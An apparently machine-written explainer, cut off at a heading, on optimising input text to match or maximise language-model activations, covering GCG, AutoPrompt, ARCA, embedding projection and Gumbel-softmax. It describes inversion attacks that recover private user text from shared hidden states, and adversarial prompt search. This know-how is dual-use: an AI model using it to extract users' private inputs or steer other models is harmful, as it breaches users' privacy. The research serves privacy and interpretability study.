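# Searching for Input Text That Reproduces a Target Activation in a Language Model

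## What it means to search for text that matches an activation

A language model predicts how a text continues. To do this, it converts the text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and researchers call the values it computes along the way activations. Anyone who has the model can run it on a sentence and record the activations. The reverse problem is to find a text that produces a chosen activation. The target may be a vector from inside the model, or high activity in one component that is strongly active on some texts and inactive on others. A search algorithm is one way to find such a text. It proposes a text, runs the model on it, measures how close the activation is to the target, changes the text and tries again.

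Privacy researchers search for text that matches an activation to learn whether a stranger who obtains a model's activations could recover the private message behind them. Interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a neural network do, want to know what kind of text a given part responds to. The two groups use mostly the same algorithms but define success differently.

### From tokens to hidden states

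A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use as a small test case, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Llama-3 8B, a 2024 model from Meta, has more than 120,000. The model then looks up each token's row in a large table called the embedding matrix. Each row has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama-3 8B.

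These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest GPT-2 and 32 in Llama-3 8B. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe each layer as two steps. An attention step moves information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither step overwrites what was there. Each adds its result to the existing vector, so that

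vector after the layer = vector before the layer + what the layer computes.

The running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one token position after one layer is a hidden state. For "bank" in "river bank" and "savings bank", the model looks up the same row of the embedding matrix, but attention then adds information from the preceding word, so by the later layers the hidden states at "bank" differ. In models that generate text, attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the fifth token depends only on the first five tokens.

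### Neurons, directions and latents

Looking at the several thousand numbers in a hidden state does not show what it encodes, so interpretability researchers usually study single quantities computed from it. The oldest choice is the neuron, one unit of an MLP. A neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. According to Elhage and colleagues, an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, which gives about 3,000 per layer in the smallest GPT-2.

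More generally, one can pick any direction, meaning a fixed vector d with as many entries as a hidden state h. Its activation is the dot product h · d, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. A high value means that h points strongly along d. The feature of a neuron or direction is whatever property of the text makes it active. Researchers hope that this will be something a person can name, such as French text or the start of a list.

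Often it is not. In a study of image networks, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, show a neuron that responds to cats, to foxes and also to cars. A common explanation is that networks encode far more features than they have dimensions, and so must spread them over overlapping directions. Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, are an attempt to pull these apart. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, write it as

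ĥ = W_dec f(W_enc h + b_enc) + b_dec,

where ĥ is the reconstruction of h, the W's are matrices and the b's vectors of constants that the SAE learns, and f turns the encoded values into a long list of activations that are mostly zero. Each entry in that list is an SAE latent, and its value says how much of the latent's direction the hidden state contains. Latents tend to have more uniform features than neurons do, though the case for preferring them is less settled than it looked a few years ago: Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found MLP neurons to be as sparse a basis as SAEs. Both remain in use as targets for search.

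### Three things to aim at

The target of a search is what it tries to reproduce. In this section, x is a candidate text, hₜ(x) is the hidden state it produces at position t of a chosen layer, and g is a vector the searcher already has.

The richest target is a full sequence of hidden states, one for every token of an unknown text. The search then looks for the x that minimises

Σₜ ‖hₜ(x) − gₜ‖²,

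the squared distance between candidate and target, summed over positions. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, study this case and list the places where such sequences leave their owner's hands. A phone may run the first few layers of a model itself and send only the hidden states to a server that finishes the computation. A document-retrieval system may store hidden states of confidential files for reuse. In both arrangements the raw text stays at home, and people have treated that as protection. Dong, Meng and colleagues add a less obvious case in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025). Because hidden states carry signs of factual error and of attempts to misuse a model, a company may show them to an outside safety auditor, who could quietly keep them and work out what the users had typed.

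Sometimes the searcher has only one vector for the whole text, and minimises

‖h(x) − g‖².

Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, posed the problem this way for sentence embeddings, which are single vectors that represent whole sentences in search engines and classifiers. Such a vector may be the hidden state at the last token or the average of the hidden states at all tokens. Their motive was also privacy, since applications send these vectors to outside services on the assumption that they are safer to share than the text. A single vector gives the searcher much less information than the hidden states at every position. For a ten-token text in the smallest GPT-2, it has 768 numbers, compared with 7,680 for all positions at one layer. Song and Raghunathan tried to recover only the set of words, without their order.

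Interpretability researchers mostly want something else. They have no vector to match and often no particular text in mind; they have a neuron, a direction or a latent, and they look for the x that maximises its activation. For a direction the objective is

h(x) · d,

usually with h taken at the last token. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, applied one algorithm to neurons, to random directions in the residual stream and to the score a model gives to a chosen next word. Any quantity will do as long as one can differentiate it with respect to the input.

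A distance cannot fall below zero, so a searcher who is minimising one knows the match is exact when it reaches zero. In an experiment, the searcher can also check the answer against the true text. But if a search that maximises an activation stops at 10, the searcher can't tell from that number alone whether another text would reach 15, and there is no original text to check the answer against.

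### From images to text

The idea comes from research on image networks. *Feature Visualization* traces it to work by Erhan and colleagues in 2009. The method starts from random noise, computes how each pixel should change to make a chosen neuron more active, changes all the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, later matched a whole vector. They minimised the squared distance between the representation of a synthetic image and that of a real one, with an added term that favoured natural-looking pictures. From the 1,000 numbers near the output of a network, they produced five different reconstructions of the same photograph, all practically equivalent when measured by those numbers. They treated this as a finding, because the differences between the pictures showed what the network had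 discarded. Soon afterwards, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, took the alternative approach of training a second network to output the image directly.

Image researchers also ran into a problem that the method still has. Olah and colleagues report that simply optimising an image to activate a neuron produces mostly noise and fine repetitive patterns that mean nothing to a person, even though the network responds to them strongly. They link these patterns to adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make a network respond wrongly. Researchers got recognisable pictures only by constraining what the image could look like, which made it unclear how much of the picture came from the neuron and how much from the constraint.

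Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) made the first attempt with text in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*. They worked on a small network for image captions and found five-word strings that activated its neurons more strongly than anything in a large set of captions. In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) tried a similar technique on BERT, a much larger language model from Google, but could produce highly activating sentences for only some neurons. They had more success reconstructing a sentence from the activations of an entire layer, at least for the early layers.

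Bäuerle and Wexler use the example of a pixel to explain why this search is harder for text than for images. A pixel can change from green to red in small steps, and every colour along the way is valid, but there are no such steps between the words "green" and "red". The embeddings of the two words are vectors, so one can move gradually from one to the other. However, the points in between correspond to no token, and a model's response to them is a poor guide to its response to real text. Gradient methods, which made image synthesis practical, are therefore less reliable for finding text.

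Without them, we can only try texts, and there are too many to try. GPT-2's vocabulary allows 50,257^10, or about 10^47, different sequences of 10 tokens. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10^30 years. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), which studies the related task of inverting a model's outputs, puts the limit of brute force at a single token for modern vocabulary sizes.

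There is one important exception, which applies only when the searcher has the hidden state at every position. Because attention looks only backward, the text can then be recovered one token at a time. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, and the unknown text "a b". The first hidden state depends only on the first token, so one runs the model on a, b and c separately and finds that a gives the matching state. One then runs "a a", "a b" and "a c" and compares the second hidden state to find b. The method always recovers the right text if no two tokens ever give the same state, a condition for which Nikolaou and colleagues offer a proof. Ten GPT-2 tokens require at most 10 × 50,257 tests, or about half a million, which one graphics card can handle easily. With only a single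 vector to match, or a neuron to maximise, one cannot confirm the first token before guessing the rest, because the effect of each token depends on all the others.

### Looking through a corpus instead

Most researchers who want to know what a neuron responds to run the model over a large collection of existing text, record the activations, and read the passages that activate the neuron most strongly, rather than searching in this sense. These passages are the neuron's dataset examples, and they are the baseline that any optimised text should improve on. Because people wrote them, they are readable and typical of the text the model processes in use. A corpus also supplies passages that activate the neuron moderately or weakly, whereas optimisation tends to produce only text that activates it very strongly.

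One pass over a corpus can record every neuron and latent at once, so it takes the same amount of compute however many are studied, whereas a search has to be run separately for each. Thompson and colleagues took about 200 seconds per run on one graphics card with Pythia-12B, an open model of 12 billion parameters. With their listed settings, a run tries 300 rounds of 256 candidate prompts, each 12 tokens long, or a little over 900,000 tokens. They also scanned 500 million tokens of ordinary text, which is equivalent to about 540 runs by this rough count, ignoring the compute needed for gradients. Searching is therefore the better choice for studying one neuron, even if it takes dozens of runs to get a good result, while scanning is better for cataloguing a whole layer. Cardoso and colleagues report about 80 seconds per run on a smaller model, and at that rate searching for 10,000 latents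 would still take more than nine days on one card.

A corpus is also limited to what people have written. Poerner and colleagues describe a neuron tied to the word "race" for which the best caption in their data was about horses. The optimised string mentioned both horses and motorcycles, which few captions would do, and the neuron does respond to both kinds of racing. Cardoso and colleagues describe a related weakness: if a topic and a language always occur together in the corpus, dataset examples cannot show which of them activates the latent, whereas a search can try one without the other.

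The freedom may not help a human reader. For image networks, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) reports experiments in which synthetic images helped people about as much as natural samples did, and not much more than seeing no images.

One neuron in Thompson and colleagues' experiments is active on "i.e." and on "for example", and the search found that "i.e. for example" activates it more strongly than either. The neuron may add up evidence from several phrases, or the result may be a trick string that no one would write and that reveals little about the neuron's ordinary behavior. So the main question about any text that a search returns is whether it shows what the representation encodes or merely happens to match it. It is also unclear when search does better in practice than a trained decoder, the textual counterpart of Dosovitskiy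 and Brox's second network. Once trained, the decoder is faster because it turns an activation into text without any search.

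## Choosing token swaps by gradient

A ten-token text in GPT-2's vocabulary has about half a million neighbours that differ from it in exactly one token. A search could run the model on every neighbour, move to the best one and repeat. Half a million runs are feasible once, but the search needs dozens or hundreds of rounds for each target. Most algorithms therefore use a derivative to guess which token swaps will help, and run the model only on a small sample of the promising ones.

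### A derivative for every token

A derivative measures the effect of a small change, but replacing one token with another is never small. Cardoso and colleagues describe the usual workaround, which represents each token as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix gives the same result as looking up the token's row. In a vocabulary of three tokens, for example, (0, 1, 0) returns the second row. Changing the vector to (0, 1, 0.01) adds 0.01 times the third row. No text corresponds to that input, but the model can process it, so the objective has a derivative with respect to every entry.

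For a whole text, stack the one-hot vectors into a table X with one row per position and one column per vocabulary token. Let e(v) be the embedding of token v. Let L be the loss, which is the quantity to minimise: the squared distance to a target vector, or an activation with its sign reversed. The vector that enters the model at position i is then

Σᵥ Xᵢᵥ e(v).

If ∇ᵢ is the gradient of L with respect to that vector, the chain rule gives

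∂L/∂Xᵢᵥ = e(v) · ∇ᵢ.

These values, one for each position and token, make up the one-hot gradient. Swapping the current token xᵢ for v lowers one entry of X from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so the predicted change in loss is

(e(v) − e(xᵢ)) · ∇ᵢ.

The term for the current token is the same for every v at a given position, so leaving it out doesn't change the ranking of swaps there. It matters when comparing swaps at different positions.

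One forward pass and one backward pass (the computation used in training, run from the loss back to the input) give ∇ᵢ for all positions. Multiplying those vectors by the embedding matrix then gives all half a million predictions. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) notes that this multiplication takes only as many operations as the last step of an ordinary forward pass, in which the model scores every possible next token.

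### A worked example

In a toy model, the text is one token long and the hidden state h is that token's two-dimensional embedding. The target is g = (2, 2) and the loss is ‖h − g‖². The current token is "tea", with embedding (0, 0), so the loss is 4 + 4 = 8 and its gradient is 2(h − g) = (−4, −4). For each of three possible replacements, the predicted change in loss is the dot product of this gradient with the replacement's embedding, because the embedding of "tea" is zero.

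| Replacement | Embedding | Predicted change | Actual loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "milk" | (1, 2) | −12 | 1 | −7 |
| "the" | (−1, 0) | +4 | 13 | +5 |
| "river" | (6, 1) | −28 | 17 | +9 |

The prediction correctly ranks "milk" above "the", but it ranks "river" first by a wide margin, although "river" is the worst of the three. Moving from "tea" towards "river" reduces the loss at first, but "river" is so far away that the move overshoots the target and the loss rises again. The formula doesn't account for this because it applies the initial rate of change in the loss to the whole distance between the two embeddings.

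For this loss, the prediction error is exactly the squared distance between the two embeddings, which is 5 for "milk", 1 for "the" and 37 for "river". In a real model, the layers between the embedding and the target make the function curve in more complicated ways, and the error can have either sign, but it still tends to grow with distance. *GlitchMiner*, a method for finding tokens that models handle wrongly, therefore searches only among tokens close to the current one. *GlitchMiner* (2024) explains that the estimate is more accurate in a small neighbourhood, so the search does not need to test large batches of candidates. However, a distant token takes several steps to reach, no matter how good it is.

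### From a single guess to a shortlist

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) introduced the estimate in *HotFlip* for networks that read text character by character. They were looking for small edits that would change a news classifier's answer. Their algorithm chooses the swap with the best predicted change without running the model on the alternatives. To find several swaps that work well together, it uses beam search, which carries forward a number of partly edited texts (ten in their experiments) instead of one. It scores a sequence of three swaps by adding three predictions, each computed on the text after the previous swap. It treats an inserted character as a chain of swaps that moves every later character one place to the right.

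In the toy example, an algorithm that relied only on the prediction would move to "river" and raise the loss from 8 to 17. Shin and colleagues developed AutoPrompt to find out what BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model from Facebook, had learned, by searching for prompts that would make the models fill in a blank correctly. Working on one position at a time, AutoPrompt ranks the vocabulary by predicted change, takes the best k tokens, runs the model on each to check the prediction, and keeps the one that does best. In the toy example, k = 2 would be enough for it to choose "milk" over "river". Shin and colleagues used values between 10 and 100 for most of their experiments.

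The researchers' best prompt for judging film reviews with RoBERTa placed the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the blank. With this string, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of test sentences correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt they had written themselves. A reader can learn almost nothing from the string about why it works.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, considers all positions in the same round and adds random sampling. Many later algorithms start from it. Cardoso and colleagues and Thompson and colleagues both describe its loop, which begins with any text of the desired length:

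1. Run the model on the current text and compute the loss.
2. Run the backward pass to get the one-hot gradient.
3. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the lowest predicted loss.
4. Build a batch of candidates. Each is a copy of the current text with one token, at a randomly chosen position, replaced by a random token from that position's shortlist.
5. Run the model on every candidate and compute its actual loss.
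6. Continue from the best candidate.

The search uses the gradient-based prediction only to choose which swaps to test, then keeps the tested swap with the lowest actual loss. EPO, the algorithm of Thompson and colleagues, reduces to GCG when it keeps a single text and applies no fluency penalty.

Both groups set k to 512 and tested 32 candidates per round. For a ten-token text, the shortlists then contain 5,120 swaps, and each round tests fewer than 1% of them, so luck plays a large part. If a latent responds only to one particular token at the last position, and that token is on the shortlist in every round, the chance of drawing it is about 1 in 160 per round, or 27% over the 50 rounds that Cardoso and colleagues allowed. Real latents usually also respond, more weakly, to related tokens, which makes the search easier. Even so, when Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the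 same starting text on 50 mostly difficult latents, the final activations differed by a median of 0.20 times the activation of the best dataset example.

GCG can also fall into loops when the text is very short. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) uses GCG to look for the responses that get the highest and lowest scores from reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's responses during training. The original algorithm tended to loop at lengths of two to five tokens, so the study had to use a modified version. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026), which rewrites sentences to make harder tests for translation systems, uses a simple safeguard. Its algorithm leaves a position alone if it changed in either of the two preceding rounds. It also carries forward 50 texts at a time and draws positions in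 proportion to the size of their gradients, so that it tests more swaps where they seem to matter.

### Averaging several gradients

The gradient at "tea" shows how the loss changes near "tea", while the search needs to compare tokens from all over the vocabulary. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, therefore compute the gradient at several places. Their algorithm, ARCA, works through the text one position at a time. It puts k randomly chosen tokens v₁, …, vₖ at that position in turn, computes the gradient for each, and ranks every token v by

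e(v) · (1/k) Σⱼ ∇ᵢ(vⱼ),

where ∇ᵢ(vⱼ) is the gradient with vⱼ at position i. It then tests the highest-ranked tokens exactly, as AutoPrompt does. The model can process all k versions in one batch, so the extra gradients add little time.

In the toy example, the gradient at "river" is (8, −2). Averaging it with the gradient at "tea" gives (2, −3), and the predictions are then in the correct order, with −4 for "milk", −2 for "the" and +9 for "river". But the result depends on the draw. Averaging the gradients at all four tokens gives (−1, −2.5), which puts "river" first again.

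Jones and colleagues tested the idea by choosing an output and searching for a prompt that would make GPT-2 produce it. For outputs of three tokens, ARCA succeeded in 58% of runs and AutoPrompt in 29%, counting only outputs that at least one run of any method had reached. For the names of US senators, the rates were 72% and 58%. Because the outputs were fixed in advance, averaging was the only difference in how the two algorithms ranked tokens, so it explains the gain. But a probability at the model's output is a different kind of target from a latent in a middle layer, and Cardoso and colleagues did not include ARCA among the four methods they compared on latents.

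### Testing the estimate on latents

Cardoso and colleagues tested how reliable the gradient's prediction is when the target is an SAE latent. They took 50 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. For each latent, they picked the most and least successful of six GCG searches and revisited the texts from each search. At every step, they generated 64 new candidates using GCG's method, with the shortlist extended to 1,024 tokens. They generated another 64 without the gradient, by sampling words to which the model gave a high probability at that position. They then recorded which candidates raised the activation and where each successful token ranked by gradient.

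Among the GCG candidates, a token near the bottom of the shortlist was about as likely to help as one near the top, whereas accurate predictions would have put most of the improvements near the top. However, the improvements at the highest ranks were larger, and made up a disproportionate share of the total gain. So the highest-ranked tokens are sometimes unusually good swaps, but below them the order hardly matters.

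The even spread of improvements within the shortlist of 1,024 tokens shows that the gradient cannot rank those tokens, but leaves open whether it chose them well. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the shortlist is already the top 0.4%. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the entire vocabulary, improvements were more common among tokens with favourable gradients. For the latent that responds to only one token, cutting 256,000 tokens to 512 makes the right one 500 times as likely to be drawn, provided that the shortlist includes it.

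GCG's gradient ranking excludes some useful tokens. Among candidates sampled from the model's own predictions, improvements were common at the top of the ranking and again at the very bottom. Cardoso and colleagues found that the tokens at the bottom were mostly punctuation and formatting marks, and they conclude that the gradient systematically undervalues such tokens. However, they counted improvements and did not report the share of attempts that succeeded. Language models predict punctuation very often, so if the gradient routinely ranks it low, many improvements will appear at the bottom even if punctuation succeeds no more often than other tokens. The test does show that some of the swaps GCG never considers would raise the activation.

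In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) used GCG to build strings that affect a model's output in the same way as an ordinary prompt, then removed the tokens one by one to see which mattered. In the base models, the most influential token was more often a punctuation mark than any other kind of token. In one string of 19 words and a full stop, removing the full stop changed the output about six times as much as removing the most important word. They attribute this largely to position, since punctuation tends to come last and the last token strongly affects what follows. They found the same reliance on punctuation in ordinary prompts. Since GCG produced these strings, its shortlists cannot exclude punctuation altogether.

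### Gradients against random swaps

A simpler algorithm would skip the backward pass, test a batch of random single-token replacements drawn from the whole vocabulary, and keep the best. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) includes this algorithm as a baseline for GCG. Dropping the gradient from GCG would save little time. A backward pass takes roughly as long as two forward passes, so with 32 candidates to test, the gradient adds about a tenth to the time each round takes.

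The advantage of choosing swaps by gradient is less clear when each test takes little compute. *P(Yes)* (2026) describes a search for the set of answers that a model rates most highly, in which each test reuses most of an earlier computation. Swaps chosen by gradient did better than random swaps on some combinations of model and dataset, did worse on others, and took 2.1 to 4.0 times as long. In the same time, the random version could have tested at least twice as many candidates.

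For latents, how GCG compares with gradient-free search may also depend on the layer. Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG did better than a beam search without gradients at early layers of Gemma 2 and slightly worse at the last layers. This would be expected if each additional layer made the function curve more and the gradient's prediction less reliable, but they did not measure the prediction's accuracy at each layer.

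### When a word takes two tokens

Even a perfect prediction of every swap would leave some texts out of reach. Suppose that a direction responds to the word "kayak", and that the vocabulary has no such token, so the model reads "kay" followed by "ak". Let a be 1 if "kay" is in its place and 0 otherwise, let b be the same for "ak", and let the activation be

3ab − a − b.

The activation is 0 with neither half present and 1 with both. With only one it is −1, because "kay" alone looks like a name and "ak" alone looks like a fragment, and both are evidence against a boat. Starting from 0, the derivatives with respect to a and b are both −1, so the gradient correctly predicts that either swap alone will lower the activation by 1. Testing all half a million single swaps would not find the word either, because the activation rises only when both tokens change at once. Testing every pair of neighbouring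 tokens in a ten-token text would take about 23 billion runs.

GCG can find "kay" followed by "ak" by accident. In the form that Thompson and colleagues give, the loop continues from the best candidate even if that candidate is worse than the current text, so it could accept "kay" in a round where the other 31 candidates were even worse. The gradient would then favour "ak" in the next position, but the chance of drawing that swap in the next round would again be about 1 in 160. In the meantime, any swap that removed "kay" would look like an improvement.

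To keep word fragments out of the text, one version of the method by Kalikman and colleagues leaves every multi-token word unchanged and allows only whole-word tokens as replacements. This severely restricts the search. Of a list of about 500,000 English words, only some 10,000 were single tokens in the vocabulary they used. In interpretability work, a search limited to that 2% could miss the word that a latent responds to.

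Another response is to replace several tokens together. *GREATERPROMPT* (2025), a toolkit for improving the instructions people give to models, includes a method that selects individual tokens with gradients computed through the model's own written reasoning. *Two-Stage Prompt Optimization for Few-Shot Relation Extraction* (2026) extends this kind of editing to longer stretches of text. Its algorithm finds the tokens with the largest gradients, widens each into a span while the neighbouring gradients stay large, and asks a language model to reword the span. The new wording can contain "kayak" as easily as any shorter word. However, the gradient now determines only where to edit, and the language model is likely to suggest ordinary phrases, so the search may miss the strange combinations it is supposed to be able to find.

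A search can also change every position at once if it doesn't have to use real tokens while it runs. The algorithm in *GPT, But Backwards* lets each position hold a weighted mixture of tokens and adjusts all the mixtures together. The weights on both halves of "kayak" could then increase at the same time, but in the example above the activation would stay below zero until each half had more than two thirds of the weight at its position.

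## Searching in continuous space and returning to real tokens

The weighted mixtures in *GPT, But Backwards* are one way to postpone the choice of tokens. Algorithms like this replace the text with adjustable numbers that the model can process, improve them all at once by gradient descent, and then convert the result to tokens. Each step is small, so the gradient predicts its effect much better than that of a token swap, but the final conversion to tokens is difficult.

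### Free embedding vectors

The simplest stand-in for the text is the list of vectors that enter the first layer. For ten tokens in the smallest GPT-2, that is 7,680 numbers. The algorithm starts from arbitrary vectors and repeatedly updates each one:

eᵢ ← eᵢ − γ∇ᵢ,

where ∇ᵢ is again the gradient at position i and γ is the step size. At the end, it replaces each vector with the nearest row of the embedding matrix, a step called projection.

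There should be many exact solutions, because a single target vector places only 768 conditions on those 7,680 numbers, and a neuron places only one. Few lie near real tokens. When Poerner and colleagues optimised embeddings for neurons in their captioning network, the average cosine similarity between an optimised vector and the nearest word was 0.24, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

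The projection gap is the loss of match that results:

projection gap = L(nearest tokens) − L(optimised vectors).

The gap can be large even when the match is perfect. Suppose a model reads one token with embedding (p, q) and computes h = p + 3q. The unknown token is "boat", with embedding (3, 1), so the target is 6 and the loss is (h − 6)². Gradient descent from (−0.5, 0.5) moves in a straight line to (0, 2), where h is 6 and the loss is zero.

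| Token | Embedding | Distance from (0, 2) | h | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lamp" | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 3 | 9 |
| "door" | (1, 3) | 1.4 | 10 | 16 |
| "boat" | (3, 1) | 3.2 | 6 | 0 |

Projection picks "lamp", and the loss rises from 0 to 9. The true token is the farthest of the three. Distance weights both coordinates equally, but h is three times as sensitive to q as to p and does not change along the line p + 3q = 6.

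One remedy is to run the model on several nearby tokens and keep the best, as Słowikowski and Majewski do. In the example, testing the two nearest tokens would still miss "boat". *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) also tests several nearby tokens, and adds a penalty that keeps the vectors close to real tokens during the search.

In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed that the tokens nearest to optimised vectors can be almost unrelated to what the vectors do. They optimised vectors that, placed next to an input, made GPT-2 Large perform one of five classification tasks, while penalising the squared distance between those vectors and the embeddings of an irrelevant text. They tried 62 such texts, some instructions for other tasks and some random sentences. On four of the five tasks, the vectors lost at most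 about 2% of their accuracy, while the nearest tokens reproduced the irrelevant text with a word overlap of at least 94%. One set of vectors sorted news stories by topic with 89% accuracy, although its nearest tokens exactly matched an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Vectors whose nearest tokens correctly described the task worked no better.

Khashabi and colleagues explain that each token is the nearest one for a whole region of vectors, and that a deep network can respond very differently to different points in the same region. The effect was stronger in larger models. The researchers deliberately looked for misleading cases, so their experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary search ends in one. But because such cases exist, the projected text is not evidence about the target until it passes a re-encoding check, in which the searcher runs the text through the model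 and measures how close its activation is to the target.

### Weighted mixtures of tokens

Song and Raghunathan kept the vectors among the real embeddings by making each one a weighted average of them. Every position i has an adjustable score zᵢᵥ for every token v, and the vector that enters the model is

eᵢ = Σᵥ wᵢᵥ e(v), with wᵢᵥ = exp(zᵢᵥ/T) / Σᵤ exp(zᵢᵤ/T).

The second formula is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The temperature T controls how even the weights are. Two tokens with scores of 1.0 and 0.9 get weights of 52% and 48% at T = 1, but 88% and 12% at T = 0.05, the value that Song and Raghunathan used. When the search ends, the highest-scoring token at each position becomes the answer.

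Averaging does not close the projection gap. In the example above, a mixture of 4/7 "lamp" and 3/7 "door" gives h = 6 exactly, with no weight on "boat", and projecting the mixture to a single token again gives "lamp".

Song and Raghunathan tried to recover the words of a sentence from its embedding and scored the results by F1, which combines the share of guessed words that are right with the share of true words found. The score was 57% for an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word), 36% for a three-layer transformer, and 1% for the 12-layer BERT. They suggest that optimisation gets harder with depth and that deep layers give sentences with similar meanings nearly the same vector. But depth can't be the only problem, because Dong and colleagues tried softmax mixtures on Llama-3 8B and recovered no correct tokens even from the first layer.

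For deep models, Song and Raghunathan tried to match the average of the word embeddings instead of the sentence embedding. They used 200,000 sentences to fit a linear map that predicts this average from the sentence embedding, then searched for a few words that would produce the predicted average. This raised the F1 score for BERT to 50%, but the linear map is a small trained decoder, so the improvement did not come from search alone.

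### Sampling with Gumbel noise

A blend of "lamp" and "door" is attractive only because the search evaluates the blend itself. Poerner and colleagues avoided this with the Gumbel-softmax trick, which adds random noise to the weights in every round:

w′ᵢᵥ = softmax((log wᵢᵥ + gᵢᵥ)/τ), with gᵢᵥ = −log(−log u),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each token. With noise of this form, token v comes out on top with probability exactly wᵢᵥ. If the temperature τ is low, the top token also takes nearly all the weight, so each round evaluates something close to a real text. In the example, the search would see "lamp" in four rounds out of seven and "door" in the other three. The average loss would be 12 instead of 0, and the blend would no longer look like a solution. The search begins with a high τ, which allows broad mixtures, and lowers it gradually, a process known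 as annealing.

### Early attempts to read neurons

Poerner and colleagues compared these methods with a search through captions. Their network had one half that predicted the next word of a caption and another that predicted features of the image. Free embeddings, unrestricted token weights and plain softmax mixtures all did worse than the captions. Only the Gumbel-softmax strings did better, for single output neurons and for groups of neurons inside the network. For one neuron, the best caption fragment was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48. The optimised string, "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", reached 64. (The misspelling was in the network's vocabulary.)

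They concluded that such strings are interpretable representations of neurons, assuming that a higher activation means a better representation. Strings for the image half rarely contained words like "a" or "under", so they inferred that this half does not respond to such words. Strings for the word-predicting half sometimes ended with words that fit grammatically before the predicted word. For example, the neuron that predicts "umbrella" responded most to "campbell lawn raincoat under an". Because we know what this neuron does, we can see that "raincoat" and "under an" are sensible clues and that "campbell" probably is not. If we didn't know the neuron's function, we could not tell which words were clues.

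Bäuerle and Wexler applied the same technique to BERT, starting from one of the ten corpus sentences that activated the neuron most. Even so, many runs ended with a lower activation than they began with, and some failed when only one word could change. In one of these, they tested every vocabulary token in the open position and found that "hands" activated the neuron most. The search had given "hands" a very low weight while the mixture was still broad, and annealing then narrowed the choice to three word fragments, none of which activated the neuron strongly. In another case, the best word was "for", but no word with a similar embedding ranked among the thirty most activating, so the gradient was unlikely to lead the search to it.

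They concluded that the method was too unpredictable to show what BERT's neurons respond to. They had more success reconstructing text from whole layers, which is unsurprising because a layer has far more numbers to match than a neuron. In reconstructions from some layers, "duties" became "interests" and "sites" became "venues", which suggests that those layers preserve a word's general meaning better than its identity.

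Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, optimised a single input vector for each of 924 neurons without requiring it to resemble a word. They use "neuron" to mean an individual number in the output of a layer's MLP. The optimised vectors reached an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the best word in the vocabulary. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.12, less than the 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit". For 99.7% of the neurons, the word nearest the optimised vector was not the one that activated the neuron most.

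Baeumel and colleagues concluded that single neurons do not encode words, because words produce only about 3% of a neuron's potential activation. This inference is weak because BERT never receives the vectors that produce the other 97% in ordinary use, and a neuron that responded to exactly one word could still respond more strongly to one of those vectors. The researchers also mention that their vectors may be adversarial. They tested words one at a time, so a neuron that depends on context would look unresponsive. The 99.7% figure is stronger evidence, but only against using projection to read neurons. It does not show what the neurons encode.

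They also optimised inputs for groups of neurons. For each of 100 words, they chose the neurons that the word activated most strongly relative to each neuron's maximum, and maximised their average activation. With 10 neurons, the word nearest the result was never the original, but with 250 it was the original in 67% of cases. They suggest that BERT encodes a word in about 250 to 450 neurons. But fewer input vectors activate every neuron in a larger group, so recovery would probably improve with group size regardless of how BERT stores words.

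*Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025) uses token mixtures to find a label for a feature, rather than an input that activates it. It optimises the label so that a language model given the label can predict which tokens activate the feature. In one run, the weight settled on "animal" after several hundred steps. Unlike an input that maximises activation, a label found this way has to account for the feature's response to ordinary text.

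### Projecting at every step

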